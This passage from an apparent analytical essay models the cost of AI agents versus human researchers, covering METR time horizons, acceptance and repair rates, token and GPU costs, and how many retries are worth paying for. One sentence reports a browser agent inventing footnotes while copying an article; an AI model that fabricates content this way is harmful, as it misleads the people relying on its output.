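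*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) came closer to testing a complete research project. Agents worked on two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate the acceptance rate reliably, since even if half of such results were acceptable, both would be rejected one time in four. The study provides better evidence about where the agents fell short, which was evidently not in running the experiments.

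Larger samples exist for freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents paid projects in fields like architecture, animation, data analysis and web development, and human evaluators compare each result with what a professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators judged Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, while the best agent at the benchmark's release reached 2.5%. Few of these projects resemble AI research, and many depend on visual skills that METR's suite hardly tests. The growth may matter more than the level for a cost estimate, since an acceptance rate measured on last year's agent could now be several times too low.

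Visual work is a weak point in research teams too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a screen. By that ratio, an agent with a ten-hour horizon on programming would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on screen work. The article also describes the difficulty agents had in moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site, then made up the footnotes.

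AI can be very useful to researchers despite its poor judgment and clumsy handling of screens. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced at about twice their earlier pace. People there still choose and judge much of the work, rather than handing over a whole task and accepting the answer.

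### When a rejected result needs only a repair

A maintainer who rejects a patch may only want another test or a clearer variable name. In that case, treating the patch as a complete failure exaggerates the cost of using AI. METR warned against reading its SWE-bench result as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one try and, unlike a human developer, could not respond to comments. In the earlier comparison with 18 tasks, METR estimated that code which passed all the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work before a project could merge it. For a task that takes a developer one to two hours, this is between a sixth and a half of the time needed to do it by hand.

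The running example can include such repairs. The agent fails the scoring program half the time, and a human then does the whole task. In another quarter of cases the result passes but is unacceptable, and a human repairs it for some share r of the human cost. The expected cost is

$195 + 0.50 × $1,500 + 0.25 × r × $1,500 = $945 + $375 × r

The total is $1,070 if repairs cost a third of the human cost, and $1,320 if repairing the result takes as long as starting again. Depending on r, the stricter standard therefore costs the employer anywhere from almost nothing to most of the saving.

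In research writing, r can exceed one. A writer at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey data the writer had already turned into an article. The first version lacked graphs and left out some of the survey questions. The writer gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments of one or two sentences each. Claude added the graphs and links, but the article still contained many inaccuracies and unexplained terms, and new faults appeared. The writer concluded that it would be better to rewrite it from scratch. An employer in that position pays for the agent, the feedback and all of the human's work.

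It can be hard to tell a small repair from a large one. In the author's other test, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had to rebuild a web page for an economic model with over forty parameters. It produced a working page with controls and graphs, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original model's, so something in the underlying calculation was wrong. Adding a missing feature takes a predictable time, but finding an error like this could mean checking the whole model.

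Both tests used older models, and the author spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, so a newer model or better instructions might have helped. The tests still suggest that r will be low when the fault is visible and local, such as missing documentation, and high when the reviewer no longer trusts the reasoning. The two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied look more like the second case, because the engineering was done and the authors still rejected the results.

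### The hours behind the human cost

METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelance contractors, who need longer than someone familiar with the project. In METR's original paper on time horizons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve some issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. Tasks in the main suite come with all the necessary information, so the gap there should be smaller.

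This correction favors humans, because an employer with an experienced person available pays for fewer hours. It also changes which point on the success curve applies to the agent. Suppose a researcher who knows the project needs five hours for a task that would take a newcomer ten. The curve gives a success rate of 65% at five hours and 50% at ten. The agent is also new to the project, so the 50% rate applies, even though the researcher's time costs only $750. A team that uses its own staff's times to read success rates off METR's curve will overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

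Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. Suppose four people try a task, and three finish it in 8, 10 and 12.5 hours while the fourth gives up after 10. METR's method gives a task length of 10 hours, the geometric mean of the three successes. An employer would have paid for 40.5 hours of work to get three finished tasks, or 13.5 hours per task. A failure rate of one in four is plausible, since people failed about half of their attempts at METR's 1.5-hour tasks.

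In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026, counting such failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47% because the tasks turned out to take people longer. If the same factor applies to a nominal ten-hour task, a person would need 12.8 to 14.7 hours to do it, and the human cost would be $1,920 to $2,205 instead of $1,500. This favors AI, since each success saves more human work.

However, the agent's success rate on that task does not change. Task length and horizon have grown by the same factor, so their ratio is still one and p is still 50%. The success rate rises only if the team's ten hours already include failed attempts. In that case, the team can leave H at $1,500 and use the longer horizon, which gives a success rate of 55% to 58%. Raising both H and p for the same task would count the correction twice.

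The 28% to 47% is uncertain for tasks this long because METR has few measured human times for long tasks, so the correction rests mainly on shorter ones. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though the available data can't show whether it did. If so, their times would be too short for an average researcher, and H would be too low for the long tasks where AI could save most. In the other direction, a company's researchers may fail less often than METR's contractors did, because they can ask colleagues for help when stuck.

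The table applies the corrections to the running example, with the cost of the attempt and its check held at $195. The rows with an insider assume that someone who knows the project needs half as long as a newcomer.

| Assumption | Human cost | Expected cost with AI | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark figures unchanged | $1,500 | $945 | 63% |
| Half of passing results acceptable | $1,500 | $1,320 | 88% |
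| The same, with repairs at a third of human cost | $1,500 | $1,070 | 71% |
| Failed human attempts counted | $1,920 to $2,205 | $1,155 to $1,298 | 59% to 60% |
| Insider available | $750 | $570 | 76% |
| Insider available, half of passing results acceptable | $750 | $758 | 101% |

Counting failed human attempts changes the comparison by a few percentage points, while the acceptance standard changes it by up to 25. The insider's speed could matter even more. If an insider were five times as fast as a newcomer, which is the low end of the range METR found on its own code, the human cost would be $300. That is less than the expected cost with AI, which would be $345 even if every result that passed the scoring program were acceptable.

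## What one attempt costs

In the running example, an attempt costs 3% of what a human would cost, or $45 for a ten-hour task. The 3% comes from one side of a dispute over whether AI agents are getting more expensive relative to people, and it covers only the agent's tokens. Research attempts often also need GPU time for experiments, which can cost far more than the tokens.

### Success depends on the budget

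An agent that has to stop after a few thousand tokens will fail at tasks it could have finished with a few million. The success curve p(t) is therefore a simplification of p(t, x), the probability that an attempt succeeds at a task of length t with a budget of x. Time horizons also depend on x, and are measured at what METR, in a 2026 note on ways to measure agents, calls a "practical plateau", where more tokens would hardly help.

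An employer has no reason to go that far on every task. With one attempt and a human fallback, the expected cost is

x + v + (1 − p(t, x)) · H

if the agent spends its whole budget. An extra dollar pays for itself only if it lowers the expected cost of the fallback by more than a dollar. With a human cost of $1,500, each extra $15 has to raise the success rate by at least one percentage point.

METR's cost data doesn't show how much an agent must spend to reach its horizon. When Ord asked for the data in 2025, METR explained that it had sometimes spent just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more. So Ord had to work from a chart METR had published with its GPT-5 results.

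### Ord's hourly costs

The chart shows how each agent's 50% horizon grows with the amount it may spend per task. At each spending level, METR counted every unfinished run as a failure. In December 2025, Ord divided the budget by the horizon the agent reached with it and called the result the agent's hourly cost. If an agent needs a budget of $240 to reach a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $120. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line of slope one.

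Ord marked two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", the curve touches the cheapest of these lines. Before that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. After it, the gain is less than 1%. At the "saturation point", the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. The last column of the table compares Ord's figures with the $150 figure for the researcher in the running example.

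| Agent | Where on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | start of the plateau | $13 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 80% |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | 27% |
| o3 | full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 233% |

By this measure, o3 at its full horizon costs more than twice as much as the researcher and still fails half the time. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, AI agents will be able to do long tasks some time before anyone can afford to use them for such tasks. He warned that the figures for OpenAI's models might be several times too high, because METR had estimated their costs from the prices of an older model,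 o1.

### The 3% ratio

An analyst writing on LessWrong in 2026 used METR's public data to reach the opposite conclusion. The analyst multiplied the number of tokens in each run by a market price and divided the result by the human cost of the task. The comparison used only successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as each model's 50% horizon. The median cost ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

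The analyst then asked how much slower progress would look if companies refused to pay more than a fixed share of the human cost. The analyst used two logistic curves, one for the probability that a run succeeds and one for the probability that a successful run stays under the cap. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of an affordable success, and the affordable horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no cap or a cap of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost.

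A cap that halved every model's horizon would leave the doubling time unchanged, so a constant doubling time doesn't show that caps have no effect on horizons. The strictest caps also removed some expensive models from the trend. For Claude Opus 4, the one model for which the analyst showed the curves at each cap, tighter caps shortened the horizon only modestly.

The two analyses differ so much mainly because Ord divided a spending limit by a horizon. Suppose an agent uses $5 of tokens for every hour of human work, however long the task. An eight-hour task then costs $40. Under a $10 limit, METR would count all the agent's eight-hour runs as failures, which would pull the fitted curve down and shorten the 50% horizon. Suppose that raising the limit to $40, so that the eight-hour successes count, gives a horizon of two hours. Ord's method would divide $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour,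 four times the agent's hourly cost on a task of any length.

GPT-5's results show the same effect. Its successes on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10. Above that limit, most of the growth in its horizon came from successes on 4- to 16-hour tasks. For the models the analyst checked, a version of Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon.

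This objection is right for a cost estimate. An employer who gives an agent a ten-hour task pays for that task, so the spending limit that longer tasks would require is irrelevant. Ord's curves remain useful for deciding how high to set the limit.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) helps explain why token bills can rise while the ratio stays flat. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, expects an agent's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a human's does. Beyond some length, the agent's cost grows as a share of the human's. A better model extends the proportional part to longer tasks, so its bills rise because it does more work. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though its curves are drawn from invented data.

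Prices also fall after a model's release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that Ord's analysis includes only models that were state of the art when they came out, so it misses how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Developers can, for instance, train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. An employer whose tasks don't get longer should therefore expect the cost ratio to fall.

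### Failed runs and token prices

The 3% is a median over successful runs, but an employer pays for every run. When the analyst included failures, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, and changed little for most other models. A budget depends on the mean, however, which a few very expensive failures can raise a great deal without changing the median.

A spending cap limits the cost of failed runs but also stops some runs that would have succeeded. If half of the successful runs on ten-hour tasks cost more than $45, a $45 cap would cut the success rate from 50% to about 25%. The employer therefore needs a higher cap, and failed runs may use all of it. Suppose the cap is $187.50, an eighth of the human cost, successful runs cost $45 on average, and every failed run reaches the cap. The average attempt then costs $116, or 8% of the human cost, and the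 expected cost of the task rises from $945 to $1,016. If the cap is a quarter of the human cost, the average attempt costs $210 and the expected cost is $1,110, still 26% below the human cost.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, measures how the choice of cap affects the cost per success on cybersecurity tasks. It calculates this cost by dividing the total spent on all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, the cost per success was high at low caps, where few attempts succeeded. It fell as the cap increased, then rose again as agents kept spending on runs that had already gone wrong. A team can find the cheapest cap for its own work the same way, by running a sample of tasks with a generous limit and recording when each success occurs.

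Token prices are another source of error in the 3%. METR's data give only the total tokens per run, so the LessWrong analyst assumed that half were input and half output, and used prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenRouter charged $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, an average of $18. Anthropic charged $3 and $15. If nine tenths of an agent's tokens were input, which is plausible for an agent that keeps rereading its own history, the average at Anthropic's prices would be $4.20, and the same run would cost less than a quarter of the estimate. The analyst did check the estimates against a few tasks whose exact costs METR had recorded, and found the estimates reasonable.

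Agents may also succeed mostly at the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the sample behind the 3% unrepresentative. The tasks an agent fails could have cost much more to complete. But METR's agents were trying to finish tasks rather than save money, so a team that optimized for cost could probably spend less.

Separate evidence suggests that the ratio stays roughly constant for longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares how long a task takes humans with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, for 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of AISI's own. Tokens grew as a power of task length, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task ten times as long takes ten times the tokens, so the cost ratio stays the same. At 0.7, the longer task takes five times the tokens, so the ratio halves. These data also include only successes, and only the one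 that used the fewest tokens on each task.

One of AISI's tests gives a rough check on the level. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In the project with Irregular, AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60 under a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, 30 million tokens cost at most $36, or 1.2% of the $3,000 that the example's researcher would cost for 20 hours. A more expensive model could easily raise this to 3% or more.

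The running example therefore keeps $45 as the token cost of an attempt, though this is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle. An employer who doesn't know what failed runs cost would do better to assume 5% to 15% of the human's cost for the task. Even at 15%, or $225, the expected cost of a ten-hour task is $1,125, three quarters of what the human alone would cost.

### What a larger budget buys

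On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, because most runs ended well before reaching it. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On a ten-hour task, that higher success rate would save $375 of human work for less than $60.

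Horizons also rise with the token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80% horizon on these tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the budget gave seven times the horizon, or about 0.65% more horizon for each 1% more budget. That is between Ord's sweet spot, where the figure is 1%, and his saturation point. AISI says it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens in earlier tests because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a horizon.

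Raising the budget at the top of the range helps much less on software tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with far larger budgets than most evaluators use and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the largest one in common use.

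| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large, and the increases were less than twofold. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

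For most research tasks, even these gains are probably too optimistic. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the agent after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An agent working on an open research question has nobody to tell it whether its answers are correct, and its employer wants a single answer rather than several to choose from.

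Because a human would do the example's ten-hour task for $1,500, a larger budget is worth spending only if it costs less than $15 for each percentage point it adds to the agent's success rate. If a tenfold budget raised success by 12 points, and the agent spent all of it, the attempt would cost $405 more and save $180 of human work. Redwood guesses that, in fields where answers are easy to check, an agent past its proportional range might need eight times the compute to double its horizon. For the example's agent, this would mean spending $360 to raise the success rate on a ten-hour task from 50% to 65%, and the expected cost would rise from $945 to about $1,040.

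### The expenditure horizon

METR's time horizon treats each task as passed or failed, but much of AI research consists of making something a little better. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work, the expenditure horizon. It is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much improvement as a human would with the same money. Agents tend to progress quickly at first and then stall, while humans progress more steadily. An employer gets at least as much from the agent on budgets below the expenditure horizon, and more from the human on budgets above it.

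METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contributors had reduced the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 142 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or 14 to 15 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled its estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

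Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026. METR let each run for up to five days and spend up to $10,000, with 32 GPUs available throughout. Training times vary from run to run, so METR repeated the agents' best solutions at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these repeats, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 followed with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

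At METR's rate, a human would charge $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup. Opus 4.8 achieved that speedup in a run with a $10,000 budget, so if it spent the full budget, the cost ratio was about 270%, not 3%. At $3,300, the agent's cost still matched what a human would charge for the same speedup, so it had gained about 1.3% by then, and the remaining $6,700 added only about 0.2 percentage points. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes worked only for this exact target.

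The human rate in these comparisons is uncertain, and the results are very sensitive to it. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR's estimate leaves out the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, so the true human cost is probably higher, which would favor the agents. The results also come from a single contest, which is a narrow basis for a general figure. People have already optimized it for two years, so further improvement is unusually hard.

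### Paying for experiments

GPU time for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. If the share was 80% for Opus 4.8, its experiments cost $8,000 and its tokens cost $2,000, which is 53% of the human price of the same speedup. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and tried hundreds of small variations. The human contributors used much less GPU time. One of them spent about $3,000 on GPUs for 18 records, or $167 per record, and mostly ran one experiment at a time on a single GPU.

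Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026) notes that METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 uses 26% fewer compute steps than Opus 4.8 for similar results. If that saving applied only to tokens, it would have cut the total cost of METR's runs by 3% to 8%. A model that chose its experiments better would save much more.

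The 3% ratio is based on token counts, so it leaves out the cost of experiments. For research that needs a training run or a large evaluation, it can be far too low. Suppose the ten-hour task in the running example requires one $500 experiment, which is about a day on an eight-GPU machine at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The attempt then costs $545 instead of $45, and the ratio rises from 3% to 36%.

A human would have to run the experiment too, so the human alternative now costs $2,000. But the human pays for the experiment once, whereas an employer who uses an agent pays for it on every attempt and may pay again when the human takes over. With one attempt, a $150 check and a human fallback, the expected cost is

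$545 + $150 + 0.50 × $2,000 = $1,695

or 85% of the cost of using the human from the start. Without the experiment, the figure was 63%. A second attempt by the agent would cost another $545, of which only $45 is for tokens, so cheaper tokens would do little to make retries affordable.

The result depends on how many experiments the agent runs and on whether anyone can reuse them. If the agent ran the experiment correctly but made a mistake in the analysis, the human can start from the existing data.

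| Experiments in the agent's attempt | Attempt cost | Cost ratio | Expected cost | Share of human-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | $45 | 3% | $945 | 63% |
| One, and the human can reuse the result | $545 | 36% | $1,445 | 72% |
| One, and the human has to repeat it | $545 | 36% | $1,695 | 85% |
| Two, and the human has to run a third | $1,045 | 70% | $2,195 | 110% |

So an agent that runs the experiment twice where a human would run it once costs more than it saves, even though its tokens are still only 3% of the human cost. A team can avoid some of this extra cost by having the agent test its code on a small version of the experiment and by requiring approval before the full run. The NanoGPT contributors similarly used a full eight-GPU machine only for their final tests.

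## How many attempts a finished task takes

When the agent in the running example fails, a human takes over at a cost of $1,500, although making and checking another attempt would cost only $195. The evidence suggests that a second attempt is much less likely to succeed than the first, which had a 50% chance. If the chances were equal, the employer would do better to let the agent keep trying.

### Retrying until an attempt succeeds

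Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that the check always tells a success from a failure. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The employer always pays for the first one. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the employer is back at the start, expecting to need another N. Therefore

N = 1 + (1 − p) · N, so N = 1/p

Each attempt costs a + v, and the expected cost per completed task is

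(a + v) / p

A ten-hour task in the running example takes two attempts on average and costs $390, or 26% of the human cost. Half of these tasks need only one attempt, and one in eight needs more than three.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio without the checking cost. Its cost-of-pass is the price of one attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer, which would be $90 for the ten-hour task. They state that the formula assumes independent attempts and treat the cost as infinite if a model never solves the problem. To compare models with people, they define a frontier cost-of-pass, the lowest cost at which any available model or a qualified human expert can solve a problem.

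Erol and colleagues applied this to ten models and six sets of problems. On hard problems, the model with the lowest price per token often didn't give the lowest cost per solved problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the average cost per problem was $15.33 if an employer could choose between a human expert and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and $2.03 if the choice was between the expert and OpenAI's o3-mini. On two-digit addition, where every model did well, Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much as OpenAI's o1. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the falling part of the frontier cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME.

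They also tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question three or four times and the most common answer counts. Voting did not reduce the frontier cost on any of the six sets. Nobody checks each answer as it arrives, so the employer can't stop at the first success and pays for every attempt. The 1/p formula is much more favorable because it assumes that somebody recognizes a correct answer as soon as it appears.

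### How the number of attempts grows with task length

Each success curve gives its own formula for the number of attempts:

- logistic: 1/p = 1 + (t/h)^b
- Weibull: 1/p = 2^((t/h)^k)
- constant hazard: 1/p = 2^(t/h)

The next table applies them to the running example, still assuming independent attempts. The percentages are the expected cost of attempts and checks as a share of the human cost.

| Task length | Logistic, b = 0.87 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard |
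|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.2 attempts (16%) | 1.3 attempts (17%) | 1.1 attempts (15%) |
| 10 hours | 2 attempts (26%) | 2 attempts (26%) | 2 attempts (26%) |
| 40 hours | 4.3 attempts (56%) | 4.9 attempts (64%) | 16 attempts (208%) |
| 80 hours | 7 attempts (92%) | 11 attempts (145%) | 256 attempts (33 times) |
| 160 hours | 12 attempts (158%) | 39 attempts (505%) | 65,536 attempts (8,500 times) |

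Doubling the length of a task squares the number of attempts if the hazard is constant, but under the logistic model it multiplies the number by only about 1.8 when the task is well beyond the horizon. The agent still gradually becomes more expensive relative to a human, whose cost doubles.

In February 2026 an analyst on the Effective Altruism Forum used the constant hazard to argue that AI agents face an exponential cost barrier. The analyst assumed an agent that has a 50% horizon of five hours and retries until it succeeds. For every hour of human work, the agent takes 80 steps at $0.22 each, which comes to $17.60, or 12% of a $150 hourly human wage. Beyond a certain task length, the agent's cost rose so steeply that cheaper tokens hardly helped.

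Ord then pointed the analyst to Hamilton's Weibull fits, and the analyst published a revised model with k = 0.7. The first two columns of figures below come from the revised model and leave out checking. The last column repeats the calculation with the logistic curve used in the running example.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Logistic, b = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.36 × human cost | 0.31 × | 0.29 × |
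| 16 hours | 1.08 × | 0.56 × | 0.44 × |
| 24 hours | 3.27 × | 0.94 × | 0.58 × |
| 40 hours | 30 × | 2.29 × | 0.83 × |
| 80 hours | about 7,700 × | 14.7 × | 1.43 × |

The barrier in the first version came mostly from assuming a constant hazard, which is no longer the best fit to METR's data. For a task of one working week, the agent costs 30 times as much as a human under one curve and slightly less than a human under another. The tasks in these rows are all longer than the agent's time horizon, where the curves differ most and there is the least data. With a cost ratio of 3% instead of 12%, every figure in the table would be about a quarter as large.

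The analyst also concluded that a longer horizon helps far more than cheaper computing under both the constant hazard and the Weibull. The revised model supports this only for the constant hazard. For an eight-hour task and an agent with a one-hour horizon, raising the horizon to five hours divides the number of attempts by 84 under the constant hazard, by about 7 under the Weibull and by less than 3 under the logistic. A fivefold fall in the price of each step divides the computing cost by five under all three, so under the logistic the price cut helps more.

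Nobody would pay 7,700 times the human cost, because an employer can stop retrying. If the employer tries the agent once and uses a human as the fallback, the expected cost in the running example is at most 113% of the human cost, even if the agent always fails. For very long tasks, the agent's savings disappear and the employer loses what it paid for one attempt and one check.

### When the same task keeps failing

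Both versions of the forum model, like the 1/p formula, assume that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 contradict this. On tasks near its two-hour horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of METR's usual six runs had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only one task in 32, rather than on two thirds of them.

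The exact thirds are based on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so each third contains fewer than five. In an example from the post, the subject of a task may have mattered more than its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks but at none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The general pattern has stronger support, since Nguyen and Fithian found it across 26 systems.

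Suppose the ten-hour tasks in the running example divide in the same way. The agent always succeeds at a third of them (p = 1), never succeeds at another third (p = 0), and has an independent 50% chance at each attempt on the rest (p = 0.5). Its average success rate is still 50%, so the success curve is the same as before. The first attempt finishes half of the tasks. A second attempt at each failed task finishes only another 8% of all tasks, and no number of retries can bring the total above 67%.

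If an agent's average success rate is 50% but it can never solve a third of the tasks, the expected number of attempts per task is infinite for an employer who never gives up. Dividing one by the average success rate gives only two. This calculation can also give too low a number when the agent can eventually solve every task. If the agent has a 90% chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, its average is again 50%, but a task takes 5.6 attempts on average.

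The simple formula still works for a team that doesn't mind which tasks get done. A team with a long list of interchangeable ideas could try each one once and drop the failures. It would pay for two attempts per success, or $390, however much the tasks differ. But it would complete only the ideas that suit the agent. Most research teams need particular results, and someone else has to produce them if the agent can't.

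Differences between tasks also change what a low success rate means. For an 80-hour task, the logistic curve gives a 14% success rate, or about one in seven. If repeated runs on the same task nearly always have the same outcome, the agent can do about one such task in seven and will fail at the others however often it tries. If the agent tries once and a human takes over when it fails, the expected cost is then 99% of the human cost, and further attempts would only add to it.

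### When to hand the task to a human

Let q_i be the probability that the first i attempts all fail, with q_0 = 1. The employer pays for the first attempt in every case, for the second with probability q_1, for the third with probability q_2, and so on. If a human takes over after n failures, the expected cost per completed task is

(a + v) · (q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(n−1)) + q_n · H

With independent attempts, q_i is (1 − p)^i. When tasks divide into thirds, q_i is 1/3 + (1/3) · (1/2)^i for i ≥ 1, because the impossible tasks are never finished and half of the remaining mixed tasks are finished on each attempt. In the running example, a + v is 13% of H.

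| Attempts before fallback | Chance that the last one succeeds, if the earlier ones failed | Expected cost, tasks in thirds | Expected cost, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $945 (63%) | $945 (63%) |
| 2 | 17% | $918 (61%) | $668 (45%) |
| 3 | 10% | $936 (62%) | $529 (35%) |
| 4 | 6% | $978 (65%) | $459 (31%) |
| No limit | – | infinite | $390 (26%) |

The second column assumes that tasks divide into thirds. If attempts were independent, the chance of success would stay at 50%, but in this column it falls quickly because most of the tasks that remain after a failure are impossible for the agent. After one failure, two thirds of the remaining tasks are impossible and one third are mixed, so the next attempt succeeds one time in six.

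Another attempt is worth its price if its chance of success, multiplied by the human cost, exceeds a + v. In the running example, the chance has to be above 13%. The second attempt just meets this condition and the third does not. The second attempt saves $27.50 per task on average, a tenth of what an employer would expect if they assumed that attempts were independent.

The right number of attempts therefore depends on how much each one costs. If a program could check the ten-hour task for free, an attempt would cost 3% of the human cost and the employer should allow four, for an expected cost of $634. If every attempt needed the $500 experiment from the previous section, the attempt and its check would together cost 35% of the human cost, and the employer should stop after one failure.

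An employer in a hurry can start both attempts at once and check the second only if the first fails. This wastes $45 of tokens whenever the first succeeds, which raises the expected cost from $918 to $940.

The agent may have a small chance of completing even the hardest third of tasks. An agent with a 10% chance per attempt fails six times in a row more than half the time, so METR's six runs aren't enough to distinguish such tasks from impossible ones. The distinction hardly matters when each attempt costs 13% of the human cost, because a task with a 10% chance isn't worth attempting at that price. It would be worth attempting if checking the result were free.

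*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) replaces the fixed groups with a Beta distribution, a curve that can put many tasks near 0% and many near 100%. Setting both its parameters to 0.21 would also produce roughly equal thirds in six runs. In the running example, this distribution gives expected costs of 63%, 62% and 64% of the human cost for one, two and three attempts. Two attempts again cost the least, but the saving over one attempt is even smaller.

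Under this distribution, retries eventually solve every task, but very slowly. After 100 attempts, 18% of tasks would remain unsolved, and halving that share would take 27 times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slowdown. For any one problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the average failure rate across all problems falls only as a power law, because those problems make up a growing share of the unsolved ones.

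The last problems can take far more attempts to solve than the first. According to METR's 2026 note on ways to measure agents, AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries per problem and over 30% with a million. A thousand times as many tries only about doubled the share of problems solved.

Switching to another agent after a failure may help more than retrying with the same one. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra correlation between one system's runs on the same task in their item-response model, because the system's ability and the task's difficulty did not fully describe how well the system suited the task. A different agent of similar ability could avoid that extra correlation, though it would face the same underlying difficulty. Their model also lets tasks from the same family share part of their difficulty, so a failure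 should lower an employer's expectations for similar tasks as well as for the one that failed.

### What predicting failure would save

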